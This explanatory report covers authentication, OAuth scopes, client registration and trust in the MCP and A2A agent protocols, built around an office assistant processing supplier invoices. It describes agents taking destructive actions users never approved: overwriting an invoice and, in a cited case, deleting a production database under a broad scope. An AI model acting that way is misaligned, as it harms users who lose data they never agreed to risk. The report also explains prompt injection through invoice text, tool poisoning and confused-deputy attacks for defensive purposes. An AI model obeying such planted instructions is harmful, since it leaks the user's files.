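# Permission and trust in agent interoperability protocols: authentication, scopes and tool descriptions in MCP and A2A

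## The protocols and the parties that must trust one another

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by choosing steps and calling other software to carry them out. Many agents now reach that software through shared protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets an AI application find and call tools and data sources, such as a folder of files or a database. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets one AI agent find another and delegate tasks to it, and a single job can need both protocols.

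Without a shared protocol, every pairing of an AI application with a tool needs its own connector. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of A2A, notes that a common standard reduces the number of connectors for N applications and M tools from N × M to N + M. Ten applications and fifty tools would need 60 connectors instead of 500. Separate connectors did have one advantage, since whoever wrote one knew both the application and the tool. Under a shared protocol, an application can call a tool whose author its developers have never heard of, so trust between them needs another basis.

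Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* credits David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers as its creators. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, described the first working version, in which Claude's desktop app started each server as a process on the user's computer and exchanged messages with it. There was little reason to check who was calling when one user ran everything on one machine, but there was more reason once servers ran on the internet.

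Google followed with A2A on 9 April 2025. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) listed more than 50 partner companies and described A2A as a complement to MCP. In June 2025, Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects. That December, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund under the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* put the number of active public MCP servers at more than 10,000. A2A reached version 1.0, its first stable release, in March 2026 and joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back A2A, though the number of supporters is weak evidence of how many agents use it. *Security Threat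 Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares MCP and A2A with two other protocols, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which builds on decentralised identifiers, and Agora, in which agents agree on the format of an exchange by sharing protocol documents.

### An assistant, a folder of invoices and another company's agent

Suppose Dana runs the office of a small furniture maker, where suppliers' invoices arrive in a shared folder. Dana's AI assistant reads the folder through an MCP file server. It sends each invoice over A2A to an outside accounting firm's agent, which checks the invoice, enters it in the books and schedules the payment.

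At least five parties are involved: Dana, the company that makes her assistant, the file server's developer, the accounting firm, and the suppliers who wrote the invoices. Most of them have never dealt with one another. This is a fairly ordinary use of the two protocols. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a restaurant manager's agent reads the inventory through MCP and negotiates an urgent ingredient order with suppliers' agents over A2A.

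### How a request travels in MCP

MCP divides the software into three parts. The host is the application Dana works with, which runs the model. Inside the host sit one or more MCP clients, and each client connects to exactly one MCP server, a program that offers tools or data. Reading an invoice goes roughly like this:

1. Dana asks the assistant to process this month's invoices.
2. The host's client asks the file server what it offers. The server returns a list of tools, each with a name, the inputs it takes and a tool description, which is the text that explains to the model what the tool does and when to use it.
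3. The host puts that list into the text the model reads. The model selects a tool, say one that reads a file, and fills in the file's name.
4. The host lets the call go ahead or stops it, perhaps after asking Dana.
5. The client sends the call. The server runs it and returns the contents of the invoice. If the server needs more input first, it replies with a request for that input, and the client sends the original call again with the answer attached.
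6. The host gives the result to the model, which may then call another tool.

The host has most of the responsibility. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), it controls which connections exist, enforces security policies and handles consent. Servers get only the context they need. The full conversation stays with the host, and one server cannot see into another. This protects Dana's privacy, since the file server's developer has no legitimate reason to read her chat. But the file server also cannot check whether Dana asked for a file or something misled the model into requesting it, because the two requests look the same when they arrive.

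The revision of 28 July 2026 took this separation further. Earlier versions opened with a handshake, in which client and server identified themselves and started a session. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the new version drops both the handshake and the session. Each request now carries its own protocol version and a list of what the client supports. A client can still request a server's capabilities in advance, but it doesn't have to. The main benefit is that any copy of a server can answer any request. However, the server has to decide whether to trust each request based on what comes with it.

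An MCP client should normally include its name and version in each request, and a server should do the same in each reply. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that the sender reports these details about itself and that the protocol does not verify them. They are meant for display, logging and debugging, and developers should not base security decisions on them. For example, a file server cannot tell from the name alone whether a request comes from Dana's assistant or from another program using that name.

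### How a task travels in A2A

In the second half of the job, Dana's assistant becomes what A2A calls the client agent, and the accounting firm's agent becomes the remote agent. The exchange starts with the remote agent's Agent Card, a document that lists the agent's identity, skills, address and authentication requirements. According to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), the card normally sits at a fixed path on the agent's web domain, although a client can also get it from a registry or from its own settings. The card has to be public so that new clients can find out which credential they need.

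For authentication, the card lists the kind of credential that the accounting agent accepts but must not contain the credential itself. Red Hat (2025), writing before version 1.0, explained that the client agent gets its credentials outside the protocol and then sends them in the HTTP header of each request. In Dana's case, the accounting firm might issue them when the two companies sign their contract. A2A sets no standard for how carefully anyone does this.

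The assistant then sends a message with the invoice attached. The accounting agent can answer a simple question with a message of its own. For more substantial work, it creates a task, which has an ID and a state. The task begins as submitted and moves to working. It may pause because the agent needs more input or another credential, and it finishes as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The assistant can check the state periodically, keep a connection open for updates, or register a web address where the accounting agent sends them. The accounting agent returns the output, perhaps a booking record with a payment date, as what A2A calls an artifact.

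The assistant receives the card, the task's states, and whatever messages and artifacts the accounting agent returns. It has no access to the other agent's model, memory, tools or plan. The designers intended this limit, which lets companies cooperate without exposing how their products work but also prevents Dana's firm from watching what happens to the invoice. Ghumare adds that in practice an A2A agent will call MCP servers. The invoice may therefore pass through several more programs that nobody at the furniture maker knows about.

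Lotfi and colleagues see the main difference between the protocols as one of control, with MCP servers as subordinate tool providers under the host's full control and A2A agents as autonomous peers. Their description of A2A seems right, but their description of MCP fits a server on Dana's own computer better than a remote one. MCP allows servers that someone else runs on the internet. The host controls whether to call such a server and what to send it, but not what the server does afterwards. A remote MCP server can therefore be about as opaque as an A2A agent.

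### What each party relies on

The people who build, run or use each program do the trusting, since software has no beliefs. They rely on certain things being true of the other programs, and if one of those things is false, somebody is harmed even though every message is correctly formatted.

| Who relies | On whom | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | Her assistant | It shows her what it is about to do and asks before the steps that matter. |
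| Dana's assistant | The file server | It is the program Dana meant to connect, its tool descriptions are accurate, and it returns the real files. |
| The file server | Dana's assistant | It is acting for Dana, and Dana may see these files. |
| Dana's assistant | The accounting agent | It belongs to the accounting firm, has the skills on its card, and uses the invoices only for bookkeeping. |
| The accounting agent | Dana's assistant | It speaks for the furniture maker and has the right to order payments. |
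| Everyone | The suppliers | An invoice contains a bill, with no instructions to the software that reads it. |

The suppliers in the last row are easy to forget because they never connect to anything. They hold no credentials and have no role in either protocol, but their text still reaches the model.

### OAuth roles and requirement words

Both protocols use web standards for identity and permission. MCP's authorization rules build on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over a password, and A2A supports OAuth alongside other schemes. In OAuth, the client is the program that requests access, and the resource server holds the data. The authorization server checks who the person is, asks what access she agrees to, and issues an access token, a credential that the client presents with each request. A token can carry scopes, which are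 named permissions such as files:read.

If Dana's file server runs on the internet, her assistant's MCP client is the OAuth client, the file server is the resource server, and her company's login service might be the authorization server. The word "client" has a different meaning in each protocol. In MCP it is the part of a host that communicates over MCP, in A2A it is the agent that delegates a task, and in OAuth it is the program that requests a token. Dana's assistant contains or is all three in this example.

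The A2A and MCP documents use capitalized keywords to show how binding each rule is. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* takes the meanings of these words from RFC 2119, an internet standard from 1997. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means that a developer may depart from the rule for a good reason, after weighing the consequences. MAY marks something optional.

Every MCP implementation MUST support the basic message format, but those that run over HTTP only SHOULD follow the authorization rules. Those that run as a local process SHOULD NOT follow them, and instead take credentials from their environment. Clients and servers MAY also agree on a scheme of their own. A developer with what seems like a good reason can therefore leave the authorization rules out of a remote server and still comply with the specification. Lotfi and colleagues make a similar complaint about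 A2A, where critical security controls appear as SHOULD or MAY. Even a MUST needs working code on one side or the other to stop a program that ignores it.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Tokens and scopes offer little protection against a dishonest supplier. A language model receives Dana's request, the tool descriptions and the contents of the invoices as one body of text, and nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from the material to work on. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing instructions in material the model will read, and the model follows them as though they came from the user. A supplier could write an invoice that directs the assistant to collect other files from the folder and send them along with the invoice. The attack doesn't always succeed, but it requires no stolen password and no bug in the file server. An attacker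 who controls a server can also put the instructions in a tool's description, a variant called tool poisoning.

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from a 1988 paper by the computer scientist Norm Hardy, which described a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

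Dana's assistant can end up in the same position. It is allowed to read the whole folder, and the supplier is not allowed to read any of it. If the assistant follows instructions in the supplier's text, the supplier gains the use of the assistant's access. A deputy can also be misused without a language model. Suppose the file server holds a powerful token for the company's cloud storage and uses it for any caller. A caller with no rights of its own then gets the server's rights.

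### Four separate questions

People often ask whether a tool call is "authorized" as if that were one question. There are at least four:

1. Who is calling? Establishing this is authentication.
2. What may the caller do? Deciding this is authorization.
3. Does the user want this particular action, now?
4. Is the tool's account of itself true?

Each answer can be right or wrong independently of the others. When the supplier's invoice leads the assistant to fetch other files, the file server receives a valid token for Dana and a scope that permits reading. The first two answers are correct, but Dana never wanted those files to go anywhere. A narrower scope would limit the damage, but it would not show what she wanted. If Dana does want an invoice read, but the tool that offers to read it also sends a copy to the server's author, then her identity, permission and wishes are all in order and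 the problem is the tool's description. If a thief uses her token to read one invoice with an accurately described tool, only the first answer is wrong.

The vocabulary makes these questions easier to confuse. The MCP architecture page assigns "user authorization decisions" to the host, a phrase that could cover a login, the grant of a scope, or a click on "allow" for a single call. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which governs the data an agent may reach, from action control, which governs, at the moment of action, what the agent may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. Action control comes closer to the third question but doesn't fully answer it, because a rule about which payments an agent may schedule can permit a payment that Dana would have refused.

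Different parties can answer these questions. The file server can check a token and its scopes with the authorization server's help. Only the host can ask Dana what she wants, because the file server has no access to the conversation and the accounting agent receives only what the assistant sends it. The fourth question is harder to assign to any one party, because a tool's description comes from the server that offers the tool, and an Agent Card comes from the agent it describes.

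## How an MCP server establishes who is calling

Suppose the furniture maker moves its invoices to a file server on the internet, and Dana's assistant connects to that server for the first time. The server must identify which person the request is for and which program sent it. Under MCP's rules, it leaves most of that work to the company's login service, which is the OAuth authorization server in this example. The file server then checks the token that the login service issues. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) compares the login service to a passport office and the MCP server to a bouncer.

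### From a refused request to an accepted one

The assistant first sends its request without a token, because it doesn't yet know where to get one. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, the file server refuses with HTTP status 401, which means the request lacks valid credentials. The refusal normally contains the address of a document called the protected resource metadata, and can specify the scope the request needs. If the address is missing, the assistant looks for the document at a standard location on the server's domain.

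The protected resource metadata names at least one authorization server that issues tokens for the file server. The assistant picks one and fetches a second document from it, which lists the addresses for logging in and getting tokens. The document also contains an issuer identifier, a web address that serves as the authorization server's unique name. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires a client to reject the document if this identifier differs from the one the client used to find it. Without this check, an attacker could publish a document on their own domain under the name of the company's login service.

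Discovery spares Dana from configuring anything, but the client has to fetch addresses from an unknown server before anyone has logged in. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how a malicious server could supply addresses inside the client's own network, so that the client fetches cloud credentials or probes internal services for the attacker. Clients should therefore require HTTPS and refuse private network addresses, including those they reach through a redirect.

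The assistant also needs a client ID, which identifies it to the login service. It then opens the login service in Dana's browser. Dana signs in, sees a page that names the assistant, and approves the access. Parecki (2025), in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP*, points out that signing in and approving access are separate steps, and that OAuth covers only the approval. The login service can recognise Dana by a password, the company's single sign-on or some other method. MCP doesn't specify which, so the file server can't identify Dana more reliably than the login service does.

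After Dana approves, the login service sends her browser back to an address where the assistant is listening, with an authorization code attached. The assistant sends the code directly to the login service in exchange for an access token. Then it repeats its request to the file server with the token in a header. The file server checks the token and returns the invoice.

Every later request must carry the token too. This matters more since the July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol. A server that has to remember something between requests, such as a half-processed batch of invoices, now gives the client a handle to send back with the next call. If the server accepted the handle as proof of identity, anyone who guessed or stole it could access Dana's batch. Under the Model Context Protocol guidance, servers must not treat a handle as proof of identity and should tie each one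 to the user ID from the verified token.

### Stolen codes and PKCE

The authorization code travels through Dana's browser, and another program might intercept it on the way. PKCE, short for Proof Key for Code Exchange, makes a stolen code useless by itself. Before it opens the browser, the assistant generates a random secret called the verifier and computes the verifier's SHA-256 hash, a fixed-length value that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original. It sends only the hash with the first request. When it redeems the code, it sends the verifier, and the login service issues a token only if

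SHA-256(verifier) = the hash it received earlier.

With PKCE, a thief who has the code, and even the hash, still lacks the verifier. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires clients to check the login service's metadata for PKCE support and to stop if none is listed. It also requires them to use the hashed method whenever they technically can. Dissanayaka allows no exception to using the hash, which seems right, since without it anyone who reads the first request already has the verifier.

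### Tokens at the wrong server

An access token works for whoever holds it. Suppose the furniture maker uses one login service for its file server, its payroll server and a note-taking server that an outside firm runs. If a token for the note-taking server also worked at the payroll server, the outside firm could use Dana's token to read the salaries.

Audience binding prevents this by tying a token to one server. The assistant names the server it intends to use in the resource parameter of both the browser request and the token request. The login service issues the token for that server only, and every other server MUST reject it. Parecki applies the same rule inside a single company, so a token for a service's MCP server shouldn't also work at the service's ordinary API.

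Clients MUST send the resource parameter whether or not the login service supports it, but the token is bound to the file server only if the login service does support it. If the login service ignores the parameter, the file server needs another way to confirm that a token is meant for it. Without one, the file server has to reject Dana's request, and a developer who wants the login to work may be tempted to remove the check. Audience binding also doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen token at the correct server, though short token lifetimes limit the damage.

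### Mix-ups between authorization servers

Dana's assistant will use many authorization servers, and an attacker may run one of them. In a mix-up attack, the assistant starts a login with the attacker's server, but a legitimate server issues the authorization code. The assistant still has the attacker's server on record for this login, so it sends the code there.

PKCE doesn't help, because the assistant sends the verifier along with the code. The resource parameter doesn't help either if the attacker's server intercepts the request before it reaches the legitimate one. The assistant needs to know who issued the response, so OAuth provides an "iss" field containing the issuer identifier of the authorization server that responded. The assistant records the identifier it expects before it opens the browser, and MUST apply the following rule before it sends the code anywhere.

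| Authorization server's metadata declares support for iss | Response contains iss | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer and rejects a mismatch |
| Yes | No | Rejects the response |
| No, or doesn't mention it | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer and rejects a mismatch |
| No, or doesn't mention it | No | Proceeds |

The client compares the two values character by character, so a trailing slash counts as a mismatch. After a mismatch, the client must not display the response's error message. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, the comparison gives no protection if the client took the expected issuer from a source it hadn't validated. This is why the earlier check on the metadata document matters.

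The last row leaves a gap, because the client proceeds if the honest login service doesn't send iss, and the attack can still work. Under the current specification, login services SHOULD send iss, but the maintainers expect to make this a MUST in a future revision. Requiring it immediately would have locked users out of every login service that hasn't added the field.

### Why a server may not pass the token on

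If the file server keeps its invoices with a cloud storage company that requires a token, it must obtain a separate one from that company's authorization server. MCP forbids the file server from forwarding the token it received from Dana's assistant, although that would be the easiest design.

Forwarding the token, which the specification calls token passthrough, can create a confused deputy. The storage service may treat the forwarded token as the file server's own, or assume that the file server has already checked it. Either way, the caller gets access that nobody decided to give. Forwarding can also cause the storage service to log the wrong party as the source of a request. Someone with a stolen token could take data out through the file server.

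The ban covers only part of the confused deputy problem. A file server that follows every rule about tokens can still use its own storage token to access files for a caller who has no right to them.

Consent can go wrong in a similar way when an MCP server connects clients to another company's service. The server may use the same client ID at that service for every MCP client. Once Dana has approved that ID, the service may store a cookie in her browser and skip the consent page next time. An attacker who has registered a client with the MCP server can then get Dana to follow a link. Because the cookie lets the request skip the consent page, the attacker obtains a token to act on Dana's behalf, though she never approved the attacker's client. Such MCP servers must therefore show their own consent page for each new client before sending the user to the other service.

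### Three ways to register a client

In most uses of OAuth, a developer knows which service a program will connect to and registers the program there in advance. But agents don't know beforehand which MCP servers they will talk to, as the engineer Kenton Varda observed (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Model Context Protocol's client registration rules offer three ways to get a client ID.

Pre-registration is the traditional method. The assistant's maker arranges an ID with the login service, or Dana registers the assistant herself and types in the details. A client that has such an ID should use it, since it reflects a real arrangement between the parties. But nobody can register a program in advance with a server that didn't exist when the program shipped.

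In Dynamic Client Registration, the assistant sends its name and callback address to an open registration endpoint and immediately receives an ID. MCP relied on this at first, and it let assistants connect to servers that had no prior record of them. An August 2025 post on the Model Context Protocol blog described the considerable trouble this caused operators of login services. Each installation normally gets its own ID, so one person who uses the same app on Windows and on a Mac creates two records, and a single application might have thousands. The login service has no safe way to tell a client that its ID has expired. Anyone can write to the database without logging in, so an attacker can flood it.

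That April, Parecki also objected that open registration removes the record of who is responsible for each program. Google, for example, requires developers to sign in before they register a program so that it has this record. Parecki expected most commercial services to refuse open registration for their main programming interfaces. The login service also has only the information that the program reported about itself, including the name that Dana sees on the consent page.

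With Client ID Metadata Documents, an approach the social network Bluesky already used, the client ID is a web address where the assistant's maker publishes a short document with the program's name and permitted callback addresses. When the assistant presents this ID, the login service fetches the document and checks that the ID inside matches the address exactly and that the requested callback address is on the list. The service has no registrations to store or expire. It can also decide which clients to accept by their domain, whether that means only a few assistant makers or any valid address.

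Carleton and Parecki (2025) proposed the change in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* and called the new method a strict improvement for the most common case, in which client and server have had no previous contact. They were arguing for their own proposal, and Parecki was also drafting the underlying standard, but their main point holds up. The maker of an unknown program can give it any name, but can't publish a document on another company's domain without breaking into it. They also acknowledged that the standard was still a draft and was little used outside Bluesky. The method brings back the problem of untrusted addresses, because the login service now fetches an address that an unknown client supplied.

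A client that supports all three methods should try pre-registration first, then a metadata document, then dynamic registration, and ask the user only if none of them works. A client MUST NOT use an ID from pre-registration or dynamic registration with any authorization server other than the one that issued it. An ID based on a metadata document works with any authorization server that supports the method.

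### An impostor on the same computer

A metadata document can't prevent another program on Dana's computer from impersonating a desktop assistant. The assistant usually receives its authorization code at a "localhost" address, which points to the computer it runs on. The document shows that the assistant's maker controls a domain, but not which program is listening at that address.

A malicious program on Dana's computer can therefore present the real assistant's client ID and receive the authorization code. The login service fetches the assistant's genuine document and shows Dana the name of an assistant she uses every day. If she approves, the malicious program gets a token. PKCE doesn't prevent this because the program started the login and knows the verifier. The iss check doesn't prevent it either, because the response came from the right login service.

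Dynamic registration has the same weakness, as Carleton and Parecki note, so the new method doesn't make things worse. The attack also requires Dana to run the malicious program and approve its access, and a program already on her computer could do a lot of harm in other ways. Under the current rules, the login service must show the callback address's host name during authorization and should add a warning when a client uses only localhost addresses, but most people probably won't know what either means.

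A stronger defence would be for the user to log in to the assistant maker's service, whose servers would then sign a short-lived statement that the program is genuine. That makes the attack harder, but an impostor might still relay its requests through the real signing service. The MCP blog suggests that operating systems could eventually attest to the identity of the programs they run. Until something like that exists, a file server has fairly strong evidence that someone signed in as Dana and approved a request, but much weaker evidence of which desktop program made it.

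### How the rules developed

MCP's first release, dated 5 November 2024, left authentication and authorization out of the core specification and allowed clients and servers to agree on their own scheme (Model Context Protocol, 2024).

The revision of 26 March 2025 added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1 and a new way of connecting over HTTP (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The framework required PKCE and recommended dynamic registration, but had no audience binding. The client used the MCP server's own address to work out where to log in (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The specification permitted a separate authorization server, but Parecki argued the following week that this method of discovery forced the MCP server to act as one too. Developers complained that they would have to build a system for issuing tokens just to put a few tools online.

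Parecki proposed separating the MCP server from the authorization server by having the MCP server publish protected resource metadata that points to the authorization server. He also showed that an authorization server doesn't need its own login page. For example, PayPal's MCP server had its own authorization and token endpoints but sent users to PayPal's existing login. The 18 June 2025 revision adopted his metadata proposal, and the rules in Model Context Protocol (2025) also require the resource parameter.

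The 25 November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol authorization rules dealt mainly with clients that a server does not already know. It recommended client metadata documents and kept dynamic registration only as an option for backward compatibility. It also required clients to verify PKCE support. Servers could now publish their own metadata at a standard address instead of pointing to it in the 401 reply. The reason given in the Model Context Protocol proposal for this change was that it would give operators more flexibility.

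By the revision of 28 July 2026, the main concern was that a client dealing with many authorization servers can easily send one server's code or credentials to another. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists the iss check and the rule that ties credentials to their issuer among the minor changes. Clients that register dynamically must now state whether they are web or desktop applications, because some login services assume a web application and reject localhost addresses. The revision also formally deprecated dynamic registration, which will remain available for at least twelve months.

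Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements, including clarifications on refresh tokens and on requests for additional scopes. Tabata also notes that the ideas behind them were already well established in OAuth. This is a good sign for security, since specialists have had years to find the flaws in these methods. It also means MCP's first authorization framework lacked protections that OAuth experts already knew about.

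### Servers outside the flow

Authorization is optional in MCP, so some remote servers may skip this flow. Only surveys of deployed servers can show how many do.

A file server on Dana's computer usually communicates with the host over standard input and output, the channels an operating system gives a program for reading and writing text. The server gets any credentials it needs, such as a key for the company's cloud storage, from its environment, which is the group of settings it receives when it starts. Dana doesn't log in, and the server has no token to check. It relies on the operating system to keep other programs out of the channel. A local server that listens over HTTP lacks this protection, and a web page in Dana's browser might be able to reach it, so it should require a token or restrict which programs can connect.

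The larger danger with a local server is to Dana. The server runs with the same privileges as the client that started it, so a malicious one may be able to read her files immediately. A client that offers one-click installation MUST show her the exact command and get her approval before running it, which protects her only if she can understand the command.

### Dishonest servers with valid tokens

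Dana learns very little about the file server from a successful login, although the server gets evidence about her. HTTPS lets her assistant confirm that it has reached the right domain, and the token shows that the login service approved her access to that server. Neither shows what the server's operator will do with her invoices. A dishonest operator can publish correct metadata, use a reputable authorization server and reject every expired token, and still copy each invoice the assistant requests.

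The authorization rules were not designed to catch this. According to the Model Context Protocol page describing its work, the group that advises on MCP's authorization proposals does not cover server identity, provenance or trust signals, which are left to separate efforts on server descriptions and registries.

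## What a scope permits and what it leaves undecided

Once the file server has verified Dana's token, it must check whether the token's scopes cover the request. Each scope is a string, such as files:read, and a token can carry several, separated by spaces, in any order. Connect2id's *How to define and manage OAuth 2.0 scopes* explains that OAuth leaves the meaning of each string to whoever deploys the system.

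People easily confuse scopes with three other things that affect what an agent can do.

| | What it is | Who sets it | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | An operation the server offers, such as writing a file | The server's developer | When the model calls it |
| Scope | A named kind of access | The service defines it, and the user or her employer grants it | From the grant until the token expires |
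| Approval prompt | A question to the user about a call | The host's developer | Just before the call |
| Policy rule | A condition that software checks, such as "never write to last year's folder" | The user or her employer | On every call it covers |

One scope can cover many tools, and one tool can require several scopes. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a server from the software company WunderGraph that works this way. A client needs `mcp:connect` to connect and `mcp:tools:read` to list the tools. To change an employee's record, it also needs `mcp:tools:call` and `employees:write`. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also allows a server to omit from its list any tool the caller's scopes don't permit.

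### How a client chooses its scopes

Dana's assistant doesn't know the file server's scopes when it first connects. Under the Model Context Protocol authorization rules, it should look for them in this order:

1. If the server's 401 refusal lists scopes, the assistant requests those.
2. If not, it requests every scope in scopes_supported, a list in the server's protected resource metadata.
3. If that list is missing too, it leaves scopes out of its request.

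The refusal takes priority over the published list because it concerns the request the assistant just made, while the list covers the whole server. A refusal can include a scope that isn't on the list.

The second step is only safe if the published list is short. Under the specification, the list is meant to contain the minimum scopes for basic use, but a developer might publish every scope the server has. A client that follows the rules will then request all of them, since it has no way to determine which ones it needs. The Model Context Protocol security guidance lists publishing every scope as a common mistake. Anyone who steals the resulting token can immediately use the riskiest tools, and revoking it interrupts all of the user's work at once. Some users will also decline when they see the long list on the consent page.

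### From reading to writing

Suppose the assistant has a token for files:read, and Dana asks it to mark the paid invoices. This means writing to the files, so the assistant needs more access. The specification calls the process step-up authorization:

1. The assistant calls the writing tool with its current token.
2. The server refuses with HTTP status 403, which means that the token is valid but insufficient, and names files:write as the missing scope.
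3. The assistant combines the scopes it requested before with the new one: {files:read} ∪ {files:write} = {files:read, files:write}.
4. It requests a token with both scopes, and the login service asks Dana to approve.
5. The assistant repeats the original call with the new token. If the call keeps failing, it gives up after a few attempts.

The union in step 3 prevents a loop that Soormally ran into with MCP's official TypeScript SDK. The SDK's client replaced its old scopes with the new one. After it gained employees:write, it no longer had employees:read, so the next read failed. It then requested employees:read and lost employees:write, and the browser kept opening for another approval.

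The specification at the time was partly responsible. It recommended that servers include the client's existing scopes in each refusal, although the underlying OAuth standard describes only the scopes that the requested resource needs. It also instructed clients to treat the scopes in a refusal as "authoritative", which a developer could take to mean that they were the complete set to request. Soormally proposed that servers name only the scopes the operation needs and that clients keep track of the rest. The July 2026 revision follows this division, which seems right because the server has the requirements for each operation and the client can keep a record of what it has already requested.

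Some clients haven't handled step-up well even without the loop. A bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, describes a client that displayed the error but required the user to log out to approve more access.

### Least privilege and the growing token

Dana's new token lets the assistant read and write files for as long as the token lasts. She approved it with a few paid invoices in mind, but files:write doesn't restrict the assistant to those invoices or to marking them as paid. If the folder also holds contracts, the assistant can probably write to those too.

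Under the specification, clients should follow the principle of least privilege, requesting only the access they need. Step-up does this well at first, because the assistant has no write access until it tries to write, but less well afterwards, because the union only adds scopes. Under the security guidance, servers should accept tokens with reduced scopes, so the assistant could go back to a read-only token once it has marked the invoices, but no step in the flow requires this. The union also includes scopes the assistant previously requested, whether or not Dana granted them, so a scope she declined at the first login may reappear on the next consent page.

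A developer who wants fewer interruptions has the opposite incentive. *OAuth Scope Aggregation* (Jia and Peng, 2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, suggests that an agent work out all the scopes a multi-step job needs and request them together from each authorization server. Jia and Peng argue that this reduces repeated consent while preserving least privilege. This holds if the agent can predict its steps, but an agent that hasn't read the invoices yet may not know whether it will need to write anything. It would then have to request files:write in case it does, or interrupt Dana later.

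### Equal names and unequal powers

Each service defines its own scopes, so files:write on the furniture maker's file server might allow edits within one folder, while the same scope on another server might allow deleting anything in the account. Servers might also differ on whether files:write includes read access. MCP requires each server to account for such hierarchies in its own scopes but doesn't standardise them. A service can also change what a scope covers without renaming it, which the security guidance lists as another mistake. Dana therefore can't rely on what she learned from one consent page when she reads the next.

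Broad scopes also hide differences between tools. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had three people label 120 MCP tools by what they do, such as sending, deleting or spending. Yan then assigned each tool a read, write or admin scope and tried to recover the labels from the scope alone. This recovered the complete set of labels for 16.7% of the tools, compared with 72.5% for a language model that read each tool's name, description and inputs. Yan's three scopes were deliberately coarse, so carefully designed scopes would probably distinguish tools better. But a user who sees "write" on a consent page has similarly little information, because the word covers both saving a draft and sending an email.

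A server should also apply its own access rules, even when a token has the required scope. If Dana has no right to see the payroll file, a token with files:read shouldn't let her assistant open it. The security guidance warns developers against relying on a token's scopes alone.

### A permitted write that Dana never wanted

Later that afternoon, the assistant finds two invoices with the same number. It treats them as duplicates and overwrites one with the other. But the supplier had reused the number for two separate deliveries, so the bill for one of them is now gone.

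The token was valid, it was meant for this server, and it carried files:write, so the file server had no reason to refuse.

WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) makes the general argument with a more dramatic case, in which an agent deletes a production database under a scope that the user granted three hours earlier. She approved a category of actions when she connected the server, but not this particular deletion. Permit.io's *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec* likewise argues that scopes set the baseline of access and that something else has to decide whether to allow each call. The gap they describe is real, though both companies sell products to fill it.

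Better scopes would not fully solve the problem. The specification lets a server work out the required scopes from the details of a call, so the file server could require a separate scope, say files:replace, to overwrite a file. Dana would then see a consent page before the first overwrite, but after she approved it, every later overwrite would go through until the token expired. The server could avoid this by requiring a new scope for every file, but the consent page would then function as an approval prompt.

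### Whether users read approval prompts

The usual proposal is that the host should ask the user about whatever a scope leaves undecided. Under MCP's rules for tools, a person SHOULD always be able to deny a call, and clients SHOULD show the tool's inputs before sending them. The protocol doesn't require any particular way of asking. Some hosts ask about every call, while others ask only about certain tools, perhaps based on the server's own risk labels.

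A permission prompt only helps if the user reads it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about Anthropic's coding agent, reports the largest test of this. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment and, partway through each session, changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

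Anthropic was arguing for replacing prompts with this check, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. But the stakes were the same throughout the session, so low stakes don't easily explain why the testers did worse as it went on. Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in real use, though most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone is weak evidence. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that people do object when they get something worth judging.

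Smaller studies had similar findings. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, found that only 3 of their 16 participants read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, often because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

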